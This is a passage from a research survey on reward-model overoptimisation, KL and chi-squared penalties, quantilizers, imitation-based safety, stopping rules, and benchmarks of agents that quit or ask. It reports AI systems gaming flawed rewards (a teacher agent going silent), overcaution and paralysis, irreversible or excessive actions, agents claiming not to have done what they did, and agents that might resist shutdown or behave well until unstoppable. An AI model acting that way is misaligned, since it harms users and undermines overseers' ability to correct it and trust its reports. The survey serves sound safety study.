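If Armstrong's approach works in practice, the varied ensemble should maintain the true score at optimisation pressures where the uniform one fails, and adding members should keep extending that range. If the gain stops after two or three members, as the measured correlations suggest, the errors come from something all current reward models share. The experimenters could then compare the minimum and mean of the members' scores in cases where at least one member detected the problem, since taking the minimum cannot help in the others.

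A good result would hold only for the pressures and tasks in the experiment. Generalising it would require a reason to expect that whenever a more capable agent finds a new kind of bad plan, at least one candidate reward will score it badly. Demski suggested studying how much the likely candidates overlap, which is a start, but nobody in the exchange had a theorem. Measuring shared errors precisely also takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on the panel's error for their mathematics task using 80 pairs of answers, but the limit was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

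## Does closeness to trusted behaviour keep an agent safe?

An agent whose reward model has undetectable errors may still be safe if it stays close to trusted behaviour. This defence works only if a small measured departure also means a small risk. A quantilizer links the two directly, because it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. A KL penalty or limit controls an average, which can stay small even when one rare action becomes millions of times as likely.

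Suppose an agent behaves exactly like the trusted policy 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it brings about outcomes that the trusted policy would reach once in a billion attempts. Its KL divergence from the trusted policy is

0.01 × log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.15

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. By comparison, drawing two answers from a language model and keeping the better one costs about 0.19 nats.

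The agent's gain depends on how quickly high values of V become rare. If V has an exponential tail, the chance that it exceeds x is e⁻ˣ, and a one-in-a-billion outcome scores about 21. If V has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1.5, the chance is x^−1.5, and a one-in-a-billion outcome scores at least a million. The table also shows what happens when the agent moves less of its behaviour onto even rarer outcomes.

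| Share of behaviour moved | Chance under the trusted policy | KL divergence | Rise in average V, exponential tail | Rise in average V, Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻⁹ | 0.15 | 0.2 | At least 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10⁻¹² | 0.02 | 0.03 | At least 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.002 | 0.003 | At least 1,000,000 |

As the agent's measured departure approaches zero, its gain shrinks with the exponential tail but grows with the Pareto tail.

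### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens with every heavy-tailed proxy. They call V heavy-tailed if, for every positive number t,

e^(tx) × P(V > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a very high score falls more slowly than any exponential. Pareto distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

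Their first theorem is that if V is heavy-tailed under the trusted policy, some policy has an average V above any chosen target and a KL divergence below any chosen limit. Such a policy can be built by giving a total probability of c/x to all outcomes that score above x, which adds at least c to the average. The KL divergence is then at most about (c/x) × log(1/P(V > x)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than x, so the KL divergence falls to zero as x increases. A further theorem extends this result to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. Neither theorem requires any assumption about how V's errors relate to U.

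The usual formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also fails when V is heavy-tailed. It divides by a total, Z, that is then infinite for every β, so there is no best policy, and the agent can always do better by aiming for a rarer and higher score.

Kwa and colleagues call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when V rises without limit and U ends up no higher than under the trusted policy. The theorem predicts that optimisation will be useless, not that it will be actively harmful. If U is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero keeps the average U close to its trusted level. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that if U is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL divergence of K can raise the average U by at most σ√(2K). By the same argument, it can lower the average by at most the same amount. With K at 0.15,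 the average U can move by at most 0.55 standard deviations.

This protection disappears if the losses themselves are heavy-tailed. Reversing the signs in the first theorem shows that a policy very close to the trusted one can then have an arbitrarily low average U. If the one-in-a-billion outcomes in the example each do a million units of harm, the agent loses an average of 10,000 units while staying within the same 0.15 nats of the trusted policy. Catastrophes are rare, extreme losses, so designers who worry about them cannot simply assume that U is light-tailed on the loss side.

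Light-tailed errors give a much better result, but only if they are also independent of U. Suppose V equals U plus such an error, U is also light-tailed, and U has no upper limit. Relaxing the KL penalty then raises the average U without limit. An error that merely averages zero at every level of U is not enough. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, U is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when U is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Nearly all the highest values of V then belong to options in that range with unusually large errors, so choosing them never pushes the average U much above 1.

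The same problem can arise without KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among outcomes with V above a threshold. If the error is independent of U and its tail is sufficiently heavier than U's, the average U of those outcomes returns to its trusted level as the threshold rises. A quantilizer chooses this way, and a smaller q means a higher threshold. Its cap still limits the harm, but with a very small q it would gain almost nothing by optimising.

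### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models to see which case applies in practice. One has 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, has 7 billion. Starling's scores were roughly normal for 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but harder to classify for random strings of tokens. The smaller model's scores for random strings were roughly normal.

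Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched for the text that Starling would rate highest. The best text they found scored 2.24, against an ordinary average of 0.33. But the chat model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13.4 nats and raise the average V by only 0.02. In the Pareto example, the agent gained at least 10,000 with a divergence of 0.15 nats.

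These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, since a heavy-tailed error would normally give V a heavy tail. However, the search may have missed higher-scoring text. Rewards from other sources could also behave differently. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent rewarded for its profits would face the problem. Designers can prevent it by limiting the reward to a fixed range, but the agent would then have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

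Even with a heavy-tailed V, training may never find the policies in the theorem. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both V and the KL divergence, with an uncertain effect on U. They are more worried about a fixed limit on KL divergence. Once an agent has found an exploit, it can raise V within that limit by making the exploit more extreme, and it may sacrifice the quality of its ordinary work to do so.

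### When the trusted policy is an imitation

The calculations so far assume that the agent is penalised for departing from a trustworthy policy. In practice, that policy is usually a model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that an agent can stay close to such a model and still do things that the people would never do.

Training pushes an imitator to give high probability to whatever the person did, but barely penalises it for giving a little probability to things the person never does. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, and an agent takes it 1 time in 100. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.04 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite. Choosing another measure doesn't fix this. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can also take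 the action 1 time in 100, because it can give any action up to 100 times the imitator's probability.

An imitator that reasons well cannot set these probabilities to zero, because in a new situation it has not seen enough to know what the person would refuse to do. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits. They let the agent wait for some event E that has never happened.

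For every hypothesis about the person, there is another that makes the same predictions until E and then predicts that the person will maximise the agent's reward. Its program needs only extra code to recognise E and search for the best plan. If the extra code takes Δ bits, this hypothesis has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. The ratio can't change before E, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until then. An agent that starts maximising reward after E therefore incurs a total penalty of at most about Δ bits, however long it acts. If Δ were 30, for example, the penalty would be at most 21 nats.

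Cohen and Hutter used nearly the same device to make a pessimistic agent safe: a world-model in which an unprecedented event ends all reward. Here, the imitator must give non-negligible probability to a model in which an unprecedented event changes how the person behaves, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit that.

More training data hardly helps. The bound doesn't depend on how long the imitator has observed the person, except that the simplest events may already have happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

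The theorem concerns an ideal reasoner that nobody can build, so they looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. In their experiment, an agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. The agent's own starting point was also Mixtral, and a specially designed network kept its KL divergence within a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. (They had first tried the usual penalty per token, but the agent either ignored it after finding a high-scoring strategy or never learned anything.)

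With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which the program rated as neutral (0.5 out of 1). The agent used most of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so each additional one used very little. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

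Cohen and colleagues point out that a budget of 10 nats allows a kind of conversation to become about 22,000 times as likely. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent while a student tries to talk. If they are right, the agent was further from the people in Mixtral's training data than from Mixtral. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations, even though the same total budget allowed less divergence per token. This supports their advice to set a budget for a whole conversation.

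The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple, non-human pattern with little penalty. It doesn't test whether plans that nearly maximise reward are simple in general, or whether an agent would wait for an unprecedented event. The pattern in this case, silence, was harmless, and Mixtral had learned from a broad mixture of text rather than from a trusted teacher.

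### An imitator that admits ignorance

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps its most credible hypotheses about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. In this invented example, it has three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis about the person | Tell jokes | Take out the garbage | Give heroin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
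| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Minimum | **0.50** | **0.30** | **0** |

An ordinary imitator averages the hypotheses' predictions, which leaves a 2% chance of heroin for an agent to amplify. The cautious imitator rules heroin out, because under two of the hypotheses the person would never give it. Its probabilities add up to only 80%, and the other 20% of the time it asks a person for help.

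If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses, the minimum probability they assign to any action cannot exceed the person's real probability of taking it. An agent's KL divergence from the cautious imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. To keep the true description in the set with probability 1 − δ, the designers must set the threshold for dropping a hypothesis below δ times the true description's prior weight. The chance of asking for help falls towards zero over time.

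The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to build this imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating the set of hypotheses with an ensemble of models. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important hypothesis. Models trained on the same text could all make the same mistake about what a person might do, just as reward models share errors about what people prefer.

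### How the true score rises and falls

If errors were light-tailed and independent of U, more optimisation would always help. In experiments with language models, it usually stops helping at some point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), two years before *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on about 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

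Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed two simple curves:

- Picking the best of n answers: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants for a given proxy, and β is unrelated to the coefficient of a KL penalty. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and falls while the proxy's score keeps rising. The language model loses all its improvement when its KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak under the first formula, and about 7.4 times under the second. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

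Larger proxies and more data delayed or reduced the decline, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped. A larger language model peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. The optimisation method mattered much more. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may be too loose or too strict for another.

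Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only stopped the model sooner on the same curve, as ending training early would. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. The decline also appears in methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the second formula fits these methods well when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

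Kwa and colleagues suggest that these declines occur because errors depend on U. Text that exploits a reward model's mistakes may also have flaws such as repetition or flattery. A KL limit can restrict how much of this text the agent produces, but the theorems do not then guarantee that the remaining optimisation will be useful.

### When to stop

If a KL penalty works like early stopping, designers need to know when to stop. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule from geometry. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. As in Skalse and colleagues' theorem, each reward function corresponds to a direction.

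An agent in the middle of the solid can move straight towards higher V, which also raises U as long as the directions of V and U are less than 90 degrees apart. When the agent reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, which still raises V but may lower U. Each further turn makes a fall in U more likely, because the remaining route rises less steeply in V.

Suppose the designers know that the directions of V and U are at most θ apart. If the agent's next move is at an angle φ to V, its angle to U could be as large as φ + θ. The move is certain not to lower U only if φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. Designers can check this without knowing U by measuring the gain in V per unit of distance. They should stop when

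gain in V / distance moved < sin θ × length of V

If θ is 30 degrees, for example, optimisation should stop once V is rising at less than half its steepest possible rate. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, for an optimiser whose gains keep getting smaller, this gives the best worst-case result of any stopping point on its path.

They tested the rule in 30,400 simulations of small worlds, including gridworlds and randomly generated ones. In each, they optimised a proxy that blended the true reward with another random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without early stopping, and never with it. But the rule stops early enough for the worst possible true reward, which is often too soon for the actual one. The average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the world.

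The experimenters knew θ exactly in those simulations, but designers usually don't. If designers underestimate θ, the agent may do as badly as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data, or from expert judgements of how good the agent's behaviour really is. But judgements of ordinary plans may give designers little information about the faces that a more capable agent will reach.

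### Charging more for rare behaviour

Other repairs change the penalty. KL divergence charges for the logarithm of how much more likely an action has become, and logarithms grow slowly. Chi-squared (χ²) divergence charges for the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a)² / π₀(a) − 1

In the opening example, the agent does something 1% of the time that the trusted policy does once in a billion attempts. The KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 100,000. If the agent instead spent 0.01% of its behaviour on outcomes that have probability 10⁻¹⁵ under the trusted policy, the KL divergence would be even smaller, but the χ² divergence would be 10 million.

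Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show what this buys. They assume that V and U have a correlation of r over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy, then

rise in U ≥ (rise in V − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² divergence of 1, the agent has to raise V by more than 0.6 to be certain of raising U. If it raises V by 0.9, U must rise by at least 0.375. The designers don't need to know how V and U compare in places the trusted policy never visits, because the bound holds only if the agent stays out of them.

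The bound requires V and U to have finite standard deviations, so it gives no protection against a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1.5, whose standard deviation is infinite. With an exponent of 2.5, V is still heavy-tailed, and a policy with a small KL divergence can raise the average V without limit. But V's standard deviation is then about 1.5, so a policy with a χ² divergence of 0.01 can raise the average by at most 0.15.

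Most KL penalties compare the agent's action probabilities with the trusted policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty instead compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step was close to the trusted policy in its actions, but over time the patients' blood glucose moved far outside the healthy range. A penalty on states detects this change directly. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a similar bound in general.

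They trained agents on flawed rewards in several environments and used the penalty strength that worked best in each. Higher scores are better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | **−1.15** |
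| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | **−11.17** |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | **−47.6** |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | **9.17** |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Comparing states as well as actions mattered most for glucose, where the penalty on actions alone did slightly worse than the trusted policy. Using χ² instead of KL usually made less difference, and it didn't always help. For pandemic policy, a KL penalty on states alone did best, at −10.24. In a language model that wrote single answers, where comparing states adds nothing, χ² reached 16.94 and KL 16.81.

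Choosing the best strength for each penalty required the true reward, which designers don't have. Laidlaw and colleagues report that χ² and state-based penalties also did well over a wider range of strengths, so a designer would have a better chance of choosing a good one. The penalty requires an estimate of how rare each state is under the trusted policy. The researchers estimate this by training a second network to tell the agent's behaviour from the trusted policy's. No realistic sample of trusted behaviour would include a one-in-a-billion state, so the network's estimate for such a state would be a guess.

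### Pessimism through χ²

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) derive a similar penalty from the theory of learning from a fixed dataset. A reward model is most accurate on the kinds of answers in its training data. They prove that its average error on a new policy's answers grows at most with the square root of one plus the χ² divergence of that policy from the one that produced the data. A χ² penalty therefore works roughly like Jin and colleagues' margins, penalising the agent for moving where there is little evidence.

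χPO changes one line of direct preference optimisation, replacing the logarithm of π/π₀ with π/π₀ plus its logarithm. If rewards run from 0 to R, no answer can become more than roughly 1 + R/β times as likely as under π₀, apart from a constant factor. With a KL penalty alone, the limit is about exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 with χPO and about 22,000 with KL alone. Adding the χ² term thus restores something like a quantilizer's cap.

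A version of the paper's main example shows the difference between using a KL penalty alone and adding a χ² term. The trusted policy chooses a safe action worth 0.5 half the time, and each of two rare actions once in 2,000 attempts. One rare action is worth 1, while the other and all the policy's remaining actions are worth 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a one-in-seven chance that neither rare action appears in the data. The learner may then guess wrong about which one is good. If it guesses wrong and β is 0.05, the KL penalty alone leads it to choose the worthless rare action 96% of the time. With the χ² term, it chooses that action about 0.5% of the time and almost always takes the safe one.

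The KL penalty would work better with a larger β. At β = 0.15, the learner chooses the worthless rare action less than 3% of the time, but it chooses other worthless actions more than 3% of the time because the penalty now holds it too close to the trusted policy. Huang and colleagues prove that in a more complicated example, the KL method cannot match χPO with any β.

With n comparisons, χPO's shortfall against any other policy π* is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is one plus the χ² divergence of π* from the trusted policy. It therefore competes well with any policy that the data cover well. The theorem assumes that people's choices follow a standard formula based on the true reward, and that the set of candidate policies includes the best one under the penalty. Like Jin and colleagues' margins, it covers errors caused by too little data, but not a consistent bias such as a preference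 for flattery.

### How far data can justify moving

Aouad and colleagues ask how large a KL budget a given amount of data can justify. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and the designers learn about these rewards from M comparisons between pairs of answers. With a KL budget of K, the best possible improvement grows roughly in proportion to

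√(min(log M, K))

The data limit the improvement because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many normal draws rises only with the square root of a logarithm. Once K reaches about log M, moving further adds risk without any expected benefit. (The full result replaces M with pM, where p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt.)

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the results for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats. Starting from 300,000 comparisons and ignoring p, the increase would improve the best result by about 9%.

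This budget concerns errors in the reward, while Cohen and colleagues' budget concerns errors in the imitation. Both budgets grow very slowly with data. The formula also assumes that true rewards are light-tailed. Designers who use it to set a budget still need separate evidence that their reward has no extreme errors and that the model their agent stays close to resembles the people they trust.

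### Testing closeness with a known demonstrator

Experimenters could separate these problems by replacing the trusted person with a program whose action probabilities they can calculate exactly. The program would never take certain harmful actions, even when a flawed reward favoured them. The experimenters would train imitators on increasing amounts of the program's behaviour. For each imitator, they would then optimise an agent for the flawed reward while limiting its distance from that imitator. They could also measure each agent's distance from the program itself, which is the distance that matters, because they know the program's probabilities.

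If closeness keeps agents safe, as its supporters hope, the two distances should converge as the data grow, and the largest safe budget should rise quickly. If Cohen and colleagues are right, agents will keep finding simple forbidden actions within nearly the same budget, especially in situations missing from the data. Running the same test with KL penalties, χ² penalties and quantilizers would show how much of the difference comes from the penalty and how much from the imitation. For a fair comparison, experimenters would have to set each penalty's strength without looking at the true reward.

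Testing whether V is light-tailed needs a different measurement. If it is, the highest score among outcomes with probability p under trusted behaviour rises at most in proportion to log(1/p). Researchers could search for high-scoring outcomes at many levels of rarity, in coding and trading tasks as well as conversation, and plot how fast the scores rise. Growth faster than this limit would be a direct warning that a KL limit cannot contain the reward's errors. Slower growth would be reassuring only about the outcomes searched, because a more capable agent could search further.

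## Can an agent be cautious enough and still useful?

A very conservative agent may do little, because doing nothing is an easy way to avoid risk. Suppose an agent checks each plan against 100 readings of its goal, and each reading has a 5% chance of ruling out any given useful plan. If these rejections were independent, only about one plan in 170 would pass, since 0.95^100 is roughly 0.006. Plausible readings overlap in many ways, so more plans would pass in practice, but each reading that designers add for safety can only remove plans. If the agent searched longer and considered 10,000 plans, about 60 would pass. Some would be good, but others would have faults that none of the readings detects.

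Byrnes, who proposed a veto on any plan with one bad part, regards paralysis as a failure but not a dangerous one. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do everything human intelligence can. He thinks people could accept early AGIs that sometimes freeze, as long as nobody relies on them in an emergency, because they could still invent technology and help design safer successors. But an AGI that always freezes is useless, and Byrnes expects its programmers to reduce its caution gradually until it does useful work. The remaining caution may not be enough to keep it safe.

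A workable setting exists only if, as programmers relax the agent's caution, it becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. They can find out by experiment when it becomes useful, but they can safely find out when it becomes dangerous in the same way only if the failures are visible and reversible. Lowering a quantilizer's q presents the same difficulty.

Byrnes kept this argument when he revised his essay on controlling AGI in January 2026, but he became more doubtful about one remedy. His detectors for conflict and confusion would shut the system down so that programmers could work out what it was considering and tell it how good or bad that was. In 2024 he thought this unrealistic mainly because the tools for reading the system's thoughts would probably be inadequate. He now also doubts that developers would work fast enough and have enough staff, given how often he expects the detectors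 to stop the system.

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which describes the main changes to the series containing this essay, Byrnes warns that a firm that keeps pausing its AGI to inspect it may lose out to a more careless competitor. He also explains why experiments may stop being a reliable guide. Today, programmers train an agent, watch what it does, then switch it off and adjust it if it misbehaves. An agent that was good enough at planning would treat this as another obstacle, and might behave well until nobody could stop it.

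### New work, unfinished work and competition

People want advanced AI for work that nobody has done before. An agent that stays close to a trusted policy has difficulty with such work because records of trusted behaviour contain few examples of it. A quantilizer's cap limits discoveries as well as accidents. Suppose a trusted engineer would propose a particular new solar cell once in a billion attempts. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer would propose it at most once in 10 million. For an even chance of proposing it, q would have to be two in a billion, and the cap would then let any accident with at least that probability under the trusted policy become certain.

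A discovery can also come from a long series of ordinary steps, each of which a trusted engineer might take. This makes the limit less severe, but if the agent gets a new allowance at every step, the bound may no longer hold for the whole sequence.

Byrnes argues that language models usually follow instructions in a common-sense way because they imitate human text, and that the same imitation keeps them from working things out far beyond what people have done. This claim is hard to test on current models because developers also train them by reinforcement learning. If that training leads to discoveries, it may do so by moving the model away from the behaviour that made it trustworthy.

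Doing nothing can be unsafe in any half-finished task, not only in an emergency. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a simulated travel assistant that has to cancel one flight and book another. Seven of the 17 models tested cancelled the first flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the traveller stranded. Stopping would have been safe before the cancellation, so an agent that relies on inaction has to look for reasons to stop before it does anything irreversible.

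Byrnes thinks developers can't avoid trading some capability for safety. Testing takes time and staff, human review slows a system down, and restricting its access to money or the internet limits what it can do. He expects some people in a competitive market, such as a founder whose company is about to fail, to choose the riskier option because they are ambitious, optimistic or desperate.

Byrnes judges a safety method by its "alignment tax", the extra time, money or computing power that a safe system needs to match an unsafe one. If no amount is enough, the tax is infinite. He would reject a method with an infinite tax if it also left the system too weak to do advanced safety research. When the tax is finite, he wants it as low as possible, since more firms will comply with a tax of 0.1% than with one of 80%. After a reader's comment, he added that it would help if outsiders could check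 which setting a firm was using.

This way of thinking assumes that developers will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, and that they choose precautions by how much safety each one gains for the usefulness lost. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes this as a common model, but points out that developers don't necessarily choose this way. A low alignment tax may therefore not be enough to make them adopt a precaution.

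### A known loss or a likely disaster

An agent that averages over many readings can avoid paralysis, but Wei Dai questioned whether it would waste resources in the long run. In the comments under Armstrong's 2019 post, he asked whether the agent's uncertainty about human values would ever go away. Armstrong replied that it would never go away completely, because the concepts themselves are fuzzy and would remain so even if the agent knew everything about the universe and human brains. Wei Dai objected that the agent would then keep using resources to satisfy values that people might have but don't. If it controlled much of the universe, the waste could be astronomical.

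Armstrong answered that people might choose to "accept the known loss" if the alternative was to maximise their best current guess and probably fail. Suppose pursuing the fuzzy goal is certain to achieve a fraction f of the value of the best possible outcome, while maximising the best guess achieves all of it with probability p and nothing otherwise. Pursuing the fuzzy goal is then better on average if f is greater than p.

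The size of f depends on how much people value additional resources. If value is proportional to resources, an agent that wastes 99% of them achieves only 1% of the possible value, so f is 0.01. If instead each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value, and 20 such increases are possible, wasting 99% loses two of the 20, so f is 0.9. The known loss is therefore easier to accept if returns diminish, as Armstrong believes.

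Wei Dai's other objection concerned corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. People could limit the waste by shutting the agent down before it had used many resources, but a fuzzy goal doesn't make the agent accept shutdown. As people became clearer about their values, they would want something different from what the agent was pursuing and might want to switch it off, so the agent would have a reason to keep them from becoming clearer. Wei Dai argued that if designers solve this problem separately, the agent's safety comes mostly from its corrigibility. He also cited Taylor, who analysed several ways to represent uncertainty about human goals and concluded that none of them would solve the problem of corrigibility.

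Armstrong agreed that his proposal was not a design for a corrigible agent. He compared it to designs for low-impact agents and said it was meant to keep an agent from behaving too badly while pursuing an imperfect goal. He was working separately on ways to infer people's actual values. Fuzziness could still reduce the harm a corrigible agent does before people intervene. But if designers can't make the agent corrigible, they may be unable to replace a fuzzy goal that turns out to be wrong or wasteful.

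### When the agent should ask

An agent that can ask a person for guidance has an alternative to doing nothing or guessing. If it averages over readings, it should ask when the answer is likely to be worth more than the delay and the person's time. If it judges plans by their worst case, it can ask when no plan is acceptable under every reading.

An agent that never stops asking questions saves people little work, but the number of questions can be limited. Suppose the agent has a list of N readings of what people allow, one of which is correct. It takes an action if every remaining reading allows it, rejects it if every reading forbids it, and asks a person when the readings disagree. Each answer rules out at least one reading, so the agent asks at most N − 1 questions and never takes a forbidden action. If it can choose questions that divide the remaining readings in half, it needs only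 about log₂ N questions. For a million readings, that is 20 questions instead of up to 999,999.

The limit is much higher if the agent can't generalise far from each answer. Suppose it describes situations by d features, each divided into ten ranges. If it has to ask once about every combination, it may need 10^d questions, which is 100 for two features and 10 billion for ten. Cohen and Hutter guarantee that handovers to the mentor eventually become rare, but not by any particular time.

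These arguments also depend on the correct reading being on the list and on people answering correctly. If the correct reading is missing, the agent may see no reason to ask about a harmful plan, and a person who doesn't understand the plan may give the wrong answer. Byrnes points out that an image classifier can show someone a puzzling picture, whereas an AGI's thoughts may be much harder to communicate.

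He considers an AGI that wants to ask for guidance, as a helpful person would, and uses its full abilities to explain what it is unsure about. This could make its questions clearer and less frequent, but the safeguard would then depend on the AGI's motivation, which the safeguard was supposed to check. For example, the AGI would have to decide whether it counts as asking for guidance to question a drunk supervisor, or to use a leading question to get the answer it wants.

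Christiano argued in 2017 that an AGI trying to be helpful would keep adjusting its preferences in directions people would like. In 2024, Byrnes was not convinced that the AGI's preferences would correct themselves if its ideas of helpfulness or communication drifted. In the current version of his essay, he says he doesn't think they would.

### Trials of stopping and asking

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would stop when a task seemed unsafe. It gave 12 models 144 tasks with vague instructions and simulated tools, including bank accounts, medical records and door locks. One prompt didn't mention quitting, another allowed it, and a third required it if the model lacked the information to act safely but forbade it if the model could safely find out more or had another safe action available. A separate language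 model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

In one task, a user asked the agent to send all their bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. With the first prompt, the agent assumed the user meant the first address and sent the money there. With the second, it noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. With the third, it stopped and asked which address to use.

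The table compares the third prompt with the first.

| Model | Tasks it quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.215 | −0.015 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.972 | −0.312 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | +0.667 | −0.153 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.330 | −0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.040 | +0.034 |
| Average of all 12 models | 25% | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Just allowing the models to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average, so most of the benefit came from telling them when to quit. The average loss of helpfulness looks negligible partly because the average includes models that rarely quit. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its original helpfulness score.

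The scoring also favours quitting. An agent that stops before doing anything risky automatically gets the highest safety score, and most models' helpfulness scores couldn't fall far because they started at around 1 out of 3. All the tasks were designed to be risky, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the third prompt would make a model abandon ordinary work. Quitting also ended the task, so nobody could answer the agent's question and let it continue.

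Liu and colleagues tested for needless stopping as well as reckless action. They created 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. An agent should complete one task in each pair. The other contains a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record, that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25% right on average.

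| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both tasks in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Some failures to abstain were harmless. Across the tasks that called for abstention, 17.8% of runs counted as failures because the agent held back but didn't clearly refuse or ask. In 19.7%, agents went ahead without any sign of refusing. In another 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed that they had not. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account lacked the money.

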